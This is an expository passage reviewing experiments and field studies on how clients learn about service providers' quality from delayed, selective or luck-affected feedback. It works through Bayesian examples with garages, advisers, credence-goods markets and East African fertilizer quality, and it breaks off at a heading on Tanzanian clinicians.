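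Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, tested people with a simulated service firm. In two experiments, longer delays led both experienced managers and other participants towards strategies with quick returns, even when other strategies were better. Delay and uncertainty also made people more likely to keep the strategy they initially favoured. The managers were more confident in their initial views, so they did worse than the others when the task didn't fit those views. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports a similar experiment in which random noise hurt learning only when delays were short. With long delays, people may have learned too little for noise to make a difference.

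Delay can also make feedback selective, because people who prefer quick returns have fewer chances to see what slower options can do. *The effect of capability building and capability erosion delays on learning*, a plan for an experiment about humanitarian work, describes this as under-sampling choices whose benefits come late.

### Judges who see only the people they chose

In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remain confident in judgments that are not very accurate. They attributed this partly to selective feedback, since someone who selects people usually finds out only how the chosen ones perform.

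A letting agent might interview 100 plumbers, 70 of them competent, and hire 50. If his interviews are worthless, 35 of the 50 he hires will be competent. He will see a success rate of 70% and may well conclude that he is a good judge of plumbers. To discover his mistake, he would need to know that 35 of the 50 he rejected were competent too. His success rate depends on how many good plumbers there are and how choosy he is, as well as on his skill.

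Hiring someone can also improve their work. If the agent's plumbers get steady work and come to know his buildings, perhaps 80% of them will do well, and he will credit his interviews with the extra ten percentage points. Einhorn and Hogarth called this a treatment effect. It makes feedback confounded as well as selective, and it can sustain the agent's false belief about his interviews for as long as he stays in business.

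### A good garage after one bad job

Clients usually make a series of choices, and each one determines what they can learn next. Suppose the car owner can use either an untried garage or the town's main dealer, which she knows succeeds on 69% of jobs. The garage has a 50% chance of being good, which makes its overall chance of success 70%, so she tries it first. The garage is good, but the first repair fails.

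As before, one failure lowers her belief that the garage is good to 33% and its expected success rate to 67%, so she moves to the dealer. She learns nothing about the garage from the dealer's repairs, so her belief stays at 33% permanently.

Each step is reasonable, but owners often leave good garages as a result. A fifth of the owners who start at a good garage will leave after the first job. If they keep making the same comparison after every job, 36% will have left within two jobs and just over half within nine. The opposite mistake doesn't last in the same way, because an owner who stays with a poor garage after some early successes continues to see its work and will eventually find out that it is poor.

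In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) simulated learners who repeated successful choices and avoided unsuccessful ones. These learners became biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because an early bad result stopped them from gathering the evidence that would have corrected their impression. Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

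The owner's belief may be correct, but she lacks information. One third of the garages that fail on the first job are good, which is exactly the probability she assigns. She would probably do better to tolerate more early failures, since another try lowers her chance of a successful repair by only about two percentage points, while a good garage would beat the dealer by 11 points on every later job. But even a perfect planner would abandon some good garages, as the economist Michael Rothschild showed for a similar problem in 1974.

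Selective feedback distorts beliefs when clients rely on the raw record. Suppose a good garage succeeds at 80% of jobs, and each car owner estimates that rate from the results they have seen, leaving only if the first job fails. A fifth of owners will leave with an estimate of 0%, while the others' estimates will eventually approach 80%. The average estimate will then be 64%, 16 points too low, even though no owner gives extra weight to bad news.

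### Beans, bees and rejected candidates

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook used a computer game in which beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Good beans added points and bad ones took them away, but players discovered a bean's value only if they chose it. In a test after the game, players mistook good beans for bad ones more often than the reverse. They were also too pessimistic about beans they hadn't seen before. When the game revealed every bean's value regardless of choice, players learned about good and bad beans roughly equally well. Because players classified the beans after the game, these results are evidence about their beliefs.

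More trials don't always correct a false belief. In *The Limits of Learning* (2018), Rich and Gureckis had people decide whether to approach cartoon bees that varied in several features. Bees were dangerous only if they had two particular features together. Many participants noticed one of the features and avoided every bee that had it, so they never found out that some of those bees were harmless. Participants who saw the outcome for every bee were less likely to keep this false rule. Rich and Gureckis call such a stable false belief a *learning trap*, and attribute this one to people attending to too few features. A car owner who had one bad experience with a small independent garage might likewise avoid all small garages, when the real problem was small garages working on unfamiliar makes.

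Elwin, Juslin and colleagues reached a less pessimistic conclusion in *Constructivist Coding* (2007), which examined what people store in memory about cases whose outcomes they never see. Suppose the letting agent's interviews have some value, so that 42 of the 50 plumbers he hires and 28 of the 50 he rejects are competent. If he remembers only the outcomes he saw, he will think 84% of plumbers are competent. If he fills the gaps by assuming that everyone he rejected was incompetent, he will think only 42% are. The true figure is 70%, so the two kinds of memory lead to opposite errors.

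When feedback was missing, participants seemed to assume the outcome they had expected, which leads to the pessimistic error. Yet their decisions were no worse than those of people with full feedback. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. An agent can be far too pessimistic about plumbers in general and still choose reasonably well between two of them.

Both the bean and the bee experiments ran for many trials in which a player could have explored with little at stake. A client risks a real repair each time she tries a garage, so she has more reason to stop exploring early. But she can ask a neighbour who still uses the garage she left, while the participants played alone and had nobody to ask.

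### Judging an adviser without the answers

Some clients never see outcomes. The provider may be an adviser whose answers they can't check, such as a doctor giving a second opinion or an expert on antiques. These clients can still compare the advice with their own opinions.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed views of advisers quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. Even without learning the correct dates, participants gave more weight to good advisers than to poor ones, perhaps because a poor adviser's dates often seemed implausible.

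These results are mostly about reliance, because the main measure was how far participants moved towards the advice. The asymmetry in reputations isn't necessarily a bias, because a very wrong date may reveal more about an adviser than a roughly correct one, just as a failed repair reveals more than a successful one.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) examined how people come to trust advisers in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*. Participants made simple visual judgments and received advice from simulated advisers who differed in accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people trust advisers who agree with them, especially when they are already confident in their own answer. When an adviser's errors were independent of the participant's, participants learned which advisers were more accurate, with or without feedback.

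Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a judge is right 70% of the time, and an adviser is right with probability $a$. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$0.7a+0.3(1-a)=0.3+0.4a$$

An adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with a client on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an adviser is the better of the two. If the adviser is in fact the better one, a client who starts from even odds would need about 226 questions on average to reach odds of 19 to 1 that this is so, compared with 32 if she learned the correct answers.

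The judge can learn more from agreement by taking her own confidence into account. Suppose she feels sure about half of the questions and gets 90% of those right, but only 50% of the rest. She learns nothing from agreement when she is guessing, but when she is sure, the better adviser agrees with her 74% of the time and the worse one 58%. By counting only the questions where she is sure, she reduces the number of questions she needs to about 106.

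All this depends on the judge and the adviser making independent errors. A third adviser who gets his information from the same website as the judge, for example, might give the same answer as her nine times out of ten, whether or not it is correct.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Agrees with the judge | Agrees when she is sure | Disagrees when she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, better | 80% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
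| Independent, worse | 60% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Uses the same website | 66% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Without seeing the correct answers, she will trust the third adviser most, although he is much less accurate than the first and almost never corrects her mistakes. She can't use her own confidence to detect this, because he agrees with her just as often when she is sure. Pescetelli and Yeung found such distortions when advisers' errors were correlated with participants' own, with trust in the absence of feedback differing predictably from trust with feedback.

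A client who chooses a financial adviser because he shares her view of the market could easily come to trust him too much, and hearing more of his opinions will only strengthen that trust. She would learn more by checking a few of his past forecasts against what happened. Even if an adviser's errors are independent of hers, she learns as much from one checked answer as from about seven unchecked ones.

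## Experiments in which luck and provider quality are mixed

Most clients learn how a job turned out, but they can't tell how much of the result was the provider's doing. Some experimenters tell participants exactly what part chance played and test whether they allow for it. Others leave participants to work out the causes for themselves, as most clients must.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

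Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to judge a doctor's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. The students judged two versions of the case, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They rated the decision on a scale from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

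The doctor knew the same facts and ran the same risk in both versions, so the scores should have been equal. Baron and Hershey call the difference *outcome bias*, and it averaged 0.70 points across seven pairs of cases. Students scored the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons and lower in 9%. In the rest they gave both versions the same score, often because they remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design may have hidden part of the effect. In one pair, students judged whether a doctor should have ordered a useless test, and they gave much the same score whether or not the patient was later cured.

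Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found the bias again. Participants whom Baron and Hershey asked about the bias said that outcomes shouldn't count, although they had taken them into account. One explanation is that judging by results is usually sensible, so people do it even in cases where it isn't. Another is that a death draws attention to the risk of surgery, which was already a reason not to operate.

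### When a result is evidence

Judging by results is sensible when the client doesn't know what the provider knew. Suppose a mechanic advises a car owner to repair an old gearbox instead of replacing it, tells her the repair has a 90% chance of holding, and it fails. If she is certain that 90% was right, whoever did the work, she learns nothing about him from the failure, because one such repair in ten fails anyway.

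A client usually has only her mechanic's word for the chance that a repair will hold. Suppose that when mechanics say 90%, the repairs of competent ones hold 90% of the time and those of incompetent ones hold 70% of the time. If her repair fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.3, or 1/3, and her belief that he is competent should fall from 50% to 25%.

A client can also learn about the odds from results. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who draws cards from a deck learns something about how many of its cards are red only if they don't already know that the deck is an ordinary one. A client who hires the same kind of provider many times often does not know the odds, at least at first.

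The students were wrong to judge by the outcome only because Baron and Hershey had told them everything that the doctor knew. Many other studies left this open, and in 1992 the same two researchers criticized work on "judgment by outcomes" for failing to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers could study the habit without settling whether it was a bias. The distinction matters a great deal for clients because they rarely know the true odds. A car owner is usually right to think less of her garage after a breakdown, but she is wrong if she still does so after learning that a stone on the motorway caused it.

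### Sure of one cause, wrong about the other

Many results depend partly on the client. A patient has to take the tablets, and a firm that orders software has to say what it wants. An earlier example showed that a record alone can't separate a garage's effect from a car's if the two always occur together. A client who is sure of her own contribution doesn't have that uncertainty, but if she misjudges her contribution, she will misjudge the provider's too.

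*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, 2018) models someone who is overconfident about their own ability and has to learn about a second cause from joint results. In a simplified example, a taxi firm's cars run an average of 12 months between breakdowns, and careful driving and good servicing each account for six of those months. The manager is certain that his drivers are excellent and account for eight months, so he concludes that the garage accounts for only four. A longer record would make him more certain of this wrong answer.

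He then acts on it. Because he thinks the garage's work is worth little, he sends the cars in less often, and he doesn't expect this to cost him anything. Suppose that for every month by which he underrates the garage, the missed servicing costs a quarter of a month between breakdowns. He underrates it by two months, so the average falls to 11.5. He still credits his drivers with eight and now puts the garage at 3.5. He cuts servicing again, the average falls again, and his estimate eventually settles where

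$$\text{error}=2+\frac{\text{error}}{4}$$

which gives an error of about 2.7 months. He credits the garage with 3.3 months instead of six. By then the cars run 11.3 months between breakdowns, exactly as he expects, so nothing in the record prompts him to think again.

A manager who underrates his drivers by two months does less harm. He overrates the garage and services the cars too often, which we assume is just as wasteful. But this time the waste lowers his inflated estimate of the garage, so his error settles at 1.6 months instead of growing. Heidhues and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their general model, where a person's mistake is self-reinforcing if he is overconfident and self-limiting if he is underconfident.

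In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Lorenz Goette and Marta Kozakiewicz tested the theory in the laboratory. They gave participants feedback that depended on both their own ability and a second, unknown quantity. Participants who overestimated their ability tended to become too pessimistic about the other quantity, as the theory predicts.

In these cases the person starts with the wrong belief. In *What to Blame?*, Alexander Coutts, Leonie Gerhards and Zahra Murad tested whether joint feedback also makes people update in their own favour. It did when the feedback combined a participant's ability with a teammate's, but not when a random quantity replaced the teammate. If this carries over to clients, they may judge fairly how much bad weather delayed a building job, but less fairly how much their own changes to the plans did, because they can blame the builder.

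### Two accounts of the same result

Often a client can think of two explanations for a result and doesn't know which is true. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) adapted the old bags-and-balls experiment to study this situation. Two "robots" each proposed a way to fill two bags with purple and orange balls, and the computer picked one robot at random to fill them. It then picked a bag and drew a ball. The 300 participants saw the ball and estimated the probability that it had come from bag A. The screen showed the correct probability under each robot's proposal, so participants only had to decide how much weight to give each robot.

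One of the pairs of robots fits the garage example well if bag A is a good garage, bag B is a poor one and a purple ball is a successful repair. The car owner thinks two accounts are equally likely. In the first, the garage determines the result, and good garages succeed five times in six while poor ones succeed once in six. In the second, good garages attract the worst cars, so they succeed only once in six, while poor garages succeed half the time. She has no reason to think her garage is either good or poor.

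| Result | Belief that the garage is good, if the garage determines results | If good garages get the worst cars | Bayesian benchmark | Belief under the better-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 83% | 25% | 60% | 83% |
| Failure | 17% | 63% | 43% | 63% |

A Bayesian owner considers both accounts and gives more weight to the one that made the result more probable. Her belief that the garage is good rises from 50% to 60% after a success and falls to 43% after a failure. An owner who adopts only the better-fitting account will conclude after a success that good garages do good work, and after a failure that good garages get the wrecks. Her confidence in the garage rises in both cases. Before the repair starts, she could predict that her belief will rise from 50% to 71% on average, which no Bayesian could do.

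The most common rule in the experiment was to adopt the better-fitting account, which matched 33% of answers to within two percentage points. Another 18% matched a plain average of the two robots' answers, which ignores the evidence the ball gives about the robots. About 12% matched the worse-fitting account, and it seems this was mostly because people had misjudged which account fitted better. Only 8% matched Bayes' rule. Some participants saw both colours of ball for the same pair of robots, and in half of these cases both estimates were on the same side of 50%.

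The average answer was still only about five percentage points from the Bayesian one. As in the experiments on the order of evidence, the average did not reflect what individuals were doing.

In a follow-up study, Aina and Schneider added a third robot that gave the correct Bayesian answer, but this made little difference, and participants still chose the best-fitting account most often. Real clients have less help. Nobody gives them a complete list of explanations, so they may never think of the second one. But they also see more than one result, and an owner who has changed her explanation after every repair for ten years might begin to notice that she keeps doing so.

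Aina and Schneider also describe an experiment in which Liang (2025) compared signals of known accuracy with equivalent signals whose accuracy was uncertain. Bayes' rule required the same belief in both cases, but people responded less to the signals of uncertain accuracy. This is one of the few results in which doubt about the evidence made people slow to change their beliefs.

### Labels that may be lies

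Online reviews raise a similar doubt, since the client can't tell which are honest. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, studied the problem with 200 envelopes, half containing five dollars and half empty. A sender with an empty envelope could label it truthfully or claim that it contained the money, and earned three dollars if the receiver opened it. Fifty-seven percent of the senders lied.

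A full envelope always carried the label "This envelope contains $5", and an empty one carried it 57% of the time. The label therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.57, or about 1.75, and raised the probability that the money was inside from 50% to 64%. Receivers named the lowest price at which they would sell an envelope with this label, and later did the same for a lottery ticket with a 64% chance of paying $5. Someone who judged the label correctly should have asked the same price for both.

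Without help, people's two prices differed by 77 cents on average, but people weren't generally gullible. Some trusted the label too much and others too little, and these errors nearly cancelled. Across the whole experiment, the 365 receivers valued the envelope at $3.16 and the ticket at $3.13 on average, and their average guess was that 56% of senders had lied.

Knapp and Stelzeneder told some receivers the true share of liars, gave others a calculator that turned any share into a probability, and gave a third group both. The gap between prices shrank by 12 to 18 cents, but the experiment had low statistical power and a change this small could have been due to chance. The help seemed to work better for men, more educated receivers and those who did well on a reasoning test, but these comparisons were exploratory.

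The third group had enough information to see that the envelope and the ticket were worth the same, yet they still priced them about 60 cents apart. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of pricing a gamble, and only a small part from doubtful labels. Each receiver also judged only one envelope, so receivers could not learn which senders were honest, as a customer who returns to the same website might.

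Knapp and Stelzeneder mention a more realistic 2023 experiment by Akesson and colleagues, in which fake product reviews led shoppers to choose worse products, at a cost of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A short lesson about fake reviews reduced this loss by nearly half. People can apparently learn to discount doubtful evidence, at least when someone warns them about it.

### Markets with honest mistakes and bad luck

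Economists study credence goods in the laboratory with a game in which a buyer has either a serious or a minor problem and doesn't know which. An expert knows, and can sell either a major treatment, which fixes both problems, or a minor one, which fixes only the minor problem. The expert earns more from the major treatment, and so is tempted to sell it to everyone. In a large 2011 experiment of this type by Uwe Dulleck and colleagues, making experts liable for inadequate treatment improved the market's efficiency, while letting them build a reputation did little.

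In most such games, the expert's diagnosis is always right and the right treatment always works. Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021) dropped each assumption in turn in *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*. In one version, the diagnostic test was right only 75% of the time, so an honest expert could recommend the major treatment by mistake. In another, the test was reliable but treatments worked only two thirds of the time. The 324 buyers each played three rounds, with a new expert each time. In half of the versions, buyers reported whether they were satisfied, neutral or unsatisfied with the expert, and the next buyer saw that rating.

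Schniter and colleagues expected experts to use uncertainty as cover for selling unnecessary treatment, but found no evidence that they did. Without ratings, 20% of experts sold unnecessary treatment when diagnosis and treatment were certain, compared with 12% when the test could be wrong and 14% when treatments could fail. With ratings, between 6% and 8% did so in each condition. The differences between the certain and uncertain conditions were small enough that they could be due to chance.

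The ratings themselves were less reassuring. Suppose a buyer believes that 8% of experts are dishonest, which is about the true share when there are ratings. A dishonest expert recommends the major treatment to everyone. If the test can be wrong, an honest expert recommends it to a quarter of buyers with minor problems. When a buyer with a minor problem is recommended the major treatment, Bayes' rule gives the probability that her expert is dishonest.

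| What happened to a buyer who took the advice to buy the major treatment | Probability that the expert was dishonest | How buyers tended to rate |
|---|---|---|
| She had a minor problem; test always right, treatment always works | 100% | Mostly unsatisfied |
| She had a minor problem; test sometimes wrong | 26% | Most often satisfied |
| The treatment failed by chance | 15% | Many more unsatisfied ratings |
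| The treatment worked, but she had a minor problem; treatments sometimes fail | 100% | No clear punishment |

Buyers who forgave a possible diagnostic error were mostly right, because three quarters of the experts they forgave were honest. But forgiving made sense only for buyers who already expected most experts to be honest. A buyer who expected half of them to be dishonest should have put the probability that this expert was dishonest at 80%. Even a trusting buyer had reason to be three times as suspicious as before, and a "satisfied" rating hid this from the next buyer.

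The buyers' reaction to failed treatments is harder to defend. Whether a treatment worked was pure chance, so the failure itself was no evidence about the expert. The 15% arises only because dishonest experts recommend the major treatment twice as often and a buyer whose treatment fails never finds out whether she needed it. Yet failure made a satisfied rating 59 percentage points less likely, while proof that the expert had sold an unnecessary treatment made it only 29 points less likely in the same version of the game. The 29-point figure must rest on a handful of ratings because so few experts cheated, but the large response to failure is well supported.

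Buyers who followed advice to take the cheaper option didn't blame the expert in the same way when it failed. Perhaps they were angry only with an expert who had profited from their bad luck. A rating may also express annoyance more than belief, since a buyer could know that the expert was blameless and still mark him down.

The next buyer can't see why a client gave a rating. Buyers were 61 percentage points more likely to consult an expert with a satisfied rating than one with an unsatisfied rating, and they showed no sign of discounting ratings that luck had affected. An expert could therefore lose later buyers because one client had been unlucky. Ratings didn't significantly raise buyers' earnings in any version of the experiment, and where treatments could fail, average earnings were slightly lower with ratings than without.

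Schniter and colleagues showed buyers only the latest rating. An average over many ratings would have smoothed out much of the luck, so real review sites may do better. Schniter's paper reports that a 2020 experiment by Balafoutas, Fornwagner and others also found that uncertain diagnosis reduces efficiency. But lower efficiency doesn't show that clients misjudged their experts, since honest diagnostic mistakes waste money on their own. The Balafoutas group returned to the subject in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World* (2023).

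### First impressions that protect themselves

When luck affects results, a client can explain away those that don't fit her opinion. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled this *confirmation bias* in 1999 with a person who sometimes misreads evidence against her current belief as evidence for it. They showed that such a person may become certain of something false and stay certain, however much evidence she receives. *Hey, what did you expect?* applies the idea to credence goods markets with a theoretical model and an experiment.

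A milder bias is enough to mislead the car owner. Suppose her garage is poor and succeeds on 60% of jobs, but after a lucky start she is 95% sure that it is good. She takes every success at face value and dismisses half of the failures as bad luck. The average change in the logarithm of her odds per job is then

$$0.6\ln\frac{4}{3}+0.2\ln\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.034$$

This is positive, so the poor garage's record will tend to make her more confident that it is good. Her belief has only about a one in four chance of ever falling back to 50%. An owner without the bias would lose confidence by an average of 0.105 per job and eventually learn that the garage is poor.

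The client may be right about how often luck matters, but she mistakenly credits it only with the failures. If luck decides half of all jobs, she has good reason to doubt that half of the failures reflect the provider's quality, and the same reason to doubt the successes.

### Slow, wrong or both

Clients should update their beliefs about a provider slowly when luck and quality are mixed, and Liang's participants updated even more slowly than they should have. But most of the errors in these experiments were of a different kind. Buyers whose treatment failed reacted too strongly to the failure, which gave them almost no information, and the taxi manager in the example grows steadily more certain of a wrong answer.

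One habit can produce opposite errors. The owner who adopts the better-fitting account raises her estimate from 50% to 83% after a success, when it should rise only to 60%. After a failure, she moves it in the wrong direction. A researcher who averaged her responses to good and bad news might conclude that she was biased in the garage's favour, or a little erratic, and miss that she was changing her account of the evidence each time.

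This owner, and one who excuses only the failures, would do better to decide before each repair what would count as the garage's fault. Revising their opinion of the garage faster wouldn't help either of them.

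## Field studies of farmers, patients and investors

To judge how well clients learn, a researcher needs to know both the provider's true quality and what clients believe about it. Few field studies measure both. Studies of fertilizer in East Africa are an exception, because a laboratory can test what is in a bag and farmers can say what they think is in it. Studies of patients and investors usually record only their choices, which depend on costs and habits as well as beliefs.

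### Good fertilizer with a bad name

Urea, the world's most widely used mineral fertilizer, should be 46% nitrogen by weight. A farmer can't see the nitrogen, so she has to judge the fertilizer by a harvest that comes months later and also depends on the rain, the soil, the seed and her own work.

Farmers in the Morogoro region of Tanzania often told the economist Hope Michelson that they didn't buy fertilizer because it was fake or bad. Her team sent mystery shoppers to 225 dealers there to buy more than 600 samples of urea and two other fertilizers, and published the results in 2021. *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it*, from the University of Illinois, reports that only a small percentage of the samples fell short of industry standards, and those only slightly. A review, *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Michelson,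 Gourlay and Wollburg, 2022), puts the share of substandard samples at 1% for urea but 15% and 63% for the other two, although their nitrogen content was off by only 6% or 7% on average.

The team also asked 165 farmers what they would pay for urea. After hearing that a laboratory had tested it and found enough nitrogen, the farmers offered about 50% more. Their offers measure how much they would rely on the urea, so the increase suggests that they had doubted it before.

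Norton (2020), in *Ambiguity and Credence Quality*, a thesis that Michelson supervised, measured farmers' beliefs about fertilizer quality directly. Norton asked 348 farmers to imagine ten people each buying a bag of fertilizer at the local market, and to say how many would get a good one. The average answer was 66%, although repeated tests had found hardly any bad urea in the region. The farmers then bid real money for three bags of urea. They bid 46% more for a bag described as laboratory-tested than for one described as local, though all three contained the same tested urea. The difference nearly disappeared among farmers who believed that all local fertilizer was good, so the bids seem to reflect beliefs about quality.

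Most of these farmers had very little experience with fertilizer, so they hadn't necessarily been slow to learn from it. Only 34% had ever bought fertilizer, and a third said they were unsure of their answer or just guessing. Their knowledge came largely from neighbours, dealers and farming advisers. A farmer who distrusts fertilizer and never buys it gets no harvest that could change her mind, so selective feedback alone could sustain the false belief.

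Farmers also judge fertilizer by its appearance. More than 30% of the samples in Michelson's study contained clumps, powder or dirt, and farmers offered less for urea that looked like this. But the urea's appearance was unrelated to its nitrogen content.

### How a poor harvest becomes a bad bag

In *Misattribution prevents learning*, Hoel, Michelson and colleagues (2024) model why farmers who do use fertilizer keep the false belief. Good fertilizer sometimes gives a poor harvest and bad fertilizer sometimes gives a decent one, so a farmer can mistake bad luck or bad management for bad fertilizer. In their simulations, this misattribution inhibits learning even when farmers use the product many times. They therefore argue that economists should class fertilizer as a credence good, although most have treated it as an experience good.

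Norton's thesis contains an earlier version of the model, which works in four steps:

1. The farmer starts with several candidate beliefs about how common bad fertilizer is, because she doesn't know which is right.
2. She uses some fertilizer and judges its quality by the whole season's harvest.
3. She updates each candidate belief accordingly.
4. She compares each candidate with the one that fits best so far and drops those that fit much worse.

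The problem starts in the second step, if the farmer blames fertilizer for crop losses caused by drought. The beliefs left after the fourth step can then be the pessimistic ones. Because harvests vary so much, she may also remain unsure for a long time which of several beliefs is right.

A simpler example shows how a farmer can get stuck even if she applies Bayes' rule faultlessly. Suppose all fertilizer is good, but 30% of harvests are poor anyway. The farmer thinks that good fertilizer gives a poor harvest only 10% of the time and bad fertilizer 70% of the time. If a share $b$ of fertilizer were bad, she would expect poor harvests at a rate of

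$$0.1(1-b)+0.7b=0.1+0.6b$$

Over many seasons she sees a failure rate of 0.3, which fits her model exactly if $b$ is one third. She therefore becomes increasingly certain that a third of all fertilizer is bad. A farmer who knew that good fertilizer fails 30% of the time would conclude from the same harvests that none of it was bad.

Farmers may expect too much of good fertilizer. In Norton's survey, they thought that 100 kilograms of the best fertilizer would add 1,180 kilograms of maize per acre. The nitrogen in 100 kilograms of urea would add only about 350, at a response rate that the review by Michelson and colleagues cites for Tanzania. The comparison is rough, since Norton didn't specify the type of fertilizer and the response varies widely between fields. But dealers told him that farmers often chose a fertilizer after seeing it on a company's trial plot, without realising that the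 plot also had the best seed, pesticides and management.

Other evidence for misattribution is suggestive. An official described tobacco farmers who complained of fake fertilizer when their plants turned yellow, although tests showed the fertilizer was pure. In survey data from Uganda, Norton also found that farmers' beliefs about fertilizer were related to how variable local rainfall had been. This fits the model and resembles the laboratory market where buyers blamed experts for treatments that failed by chance. But nobody recorded the same farmers' beliefs before and after a bad harvest, which would be a more direct test.

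Norton also simulated three remedies: subsidies, information campaigns and advice tailored to each plot. All of them improved farmers' beliefs, but none made those beliefs fully accurate. The farmer in the simpler example shows why a campaign might fall short. If she believes a campaign's claim that all fertilizer is good, she will expect one poor harvest in ten. When she gets three in ten, she will start to doubt the campaign. It would help her more to hear how often harvests are poor even with good fertilizer.

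### The disputed tests in Uganda

A study in neighbouring Uganda reached the opposite conclusion about the fertilizer. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, bought 369 samples of urea from 129 shops and found that they lacked 31% of their nitrogen on average, and that none was at full strength. Prices were similar whatever the quality, so farmers couldn't use them to judge it.

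*Low Quality, Low Returns, Low Adoption* (Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, also reports what farmers believed about quality. Farmers placed ten beans on a plate to show how likely they thought various levels of quality were. On average, they expected urea from the nearest shop to lack 38% of its nitrogen. The farmers therefore seemed well informed as a group, though even those near the same trading centre disagreed widely.

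Several researchers with conflicting findings have since questioned the laboratory results. Karachiwalla, Lybbert and colleagues, in *Devil in the details*, point out that Bold's team used a single laboratory, averaged three measurements of each sample and didn't report how much the three differed. Two other Ugandan studies from about the same time found no shortage of nitrogen in urea. Diluting urea also seems unlikely to be profitable, because it is cheap and its uniform white granules make most additives easy to spot.

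The critics encountered such an error in their own work. The East African laboratory that first tested Michelson's samples found large shortages, which would have confirmed what the farmers believed. But the team had also sent a tenth of the samples to a laboratory in the United States, which found nothing wrong. After recalibration, the first laboratory agreed. In Uganda, another team sent 115 samples of urea to two laboratories. The American laboratory found about 46% nitrogen in nearly all of them, while the Ugandan one reported figures from 20% to 70%. Pure urea can't contain 70% nitrogen, so at least some of those readings were wrong.

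Some evidence supports Bold and colleagues. Their tests of urea bought directly from a wholesaler found the correct 46% nitrogen, so their laboratory did not always read low. Luswata and Mbowa's *Revisiting Uganda's inorganic fertilizer Supply Chain* also reported low quality, based on 170 samples of several fertilizers. The International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC) found no adulteration in 50-kilogram bags in its survey, *Fertilizer Quality Assessment in Markets of Uganda*, but many small farmers buy fertilizer that shopkeepers have repacked into smaller bags. IFDC replies that reports of adulteration in small bags rest on chemical results alone, without any search for the supposedly added material.

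On balance, the evidence on urea supports the critics. Bold's team also ran field trials, but these can't resolve the dispute, because the researchers made their own weak fertilizer by mixing authentic urea with sand and used no urea from shops on the maize.

The farmers expected the shops' urea to lack 38% of its nitrogen. They had learned its quality well if the disputed laboratory figure of 31% is right, but they were badly wrong if the urea lacked none, and their close match with the laboratory was then a coincidence. Without a reliable measure of quality, even a careful survey of beliefs can't show whether the farmers had learned it.

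### How fast a careful farmer could learn

Whatever the shops were selling, the Ugandan field trials show how much farmers can learn about fertilizer quality from a harvest. The researchers grew maize with urea of five known strengths, so they could measure how much yields varied when quality stayed the same. With traditional seed, each additional percentage point of nitrogen in the urea raised yields by 49 kilograms per hectare. Fertilizer with 31% of its nitrogen missing would therefore reduce yields by about 700 kilograms per hectare. Yields also varied for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about 770 kilograms per hectare, so a farmer could easily fail to notice the loss in a single harvest.

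Bold and colleagues used these figures to model a Bayesian farmer who tries fertilizer on a small plot. She knows how nitrogen affects yields and how noisy harvests are, but initially considers every level of dilution equally likely. She wants to know whether the fertilizer will earn a 25% return, which it does if no more than 17% of the nitrogen is missing. With average luck, the time she needs to find out depends heavily on how diluted the fertilizer is.

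| Share of nitrogen missing | Harvests before she has strong evidence that it doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| More than 55% | 1 |
| More than 42% | 3 |
| More than 37% | 5 |
| About 31%, the reported average | More than 10 |

Good fertilizer is even harder to recognise. Full-strength urea has only eight percentage points more nitrogen than urea that just breaks even, and the extra nitrogen adds about 380 kilograms of maize, or half a standard deviation. After ten harvests, the evidence that the fertilizer is good is usually still weak.

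The model also shows that farmers may be willing to buy an input well before they are confident in it. Bold and colleagues gave simulated farmers the beliefs that real farmers had reported, then supplied them with nearly full-strength urea. After five harvests, only 16% had strong evidence that the urea was profitable, but about 70% were willing to buy it at the market price. A researcher who looked only at purchases would conclude that farmers became confident much sooner than they did.

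Real farmers would probably need longer, because the trial plots were all managed the same way and had only one season's weather. In data the researchers pooled over several years from ordinary Ugandan farms, yields varied more than twice as much, relative to their average, than on the trial plots.

The Ugandan farmer and the farmer in Hoel and colleagues' model can see identical harvests and behave much the same for years. The Ugandan farmer learns slowly because each harvest is weak evidence, but she will eventually be right. The farmer in Hoel and colleagues' model can stay wrong however long she farms, because she has a false idea of what good fertilizer does.

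### Clinicians in Tanzania

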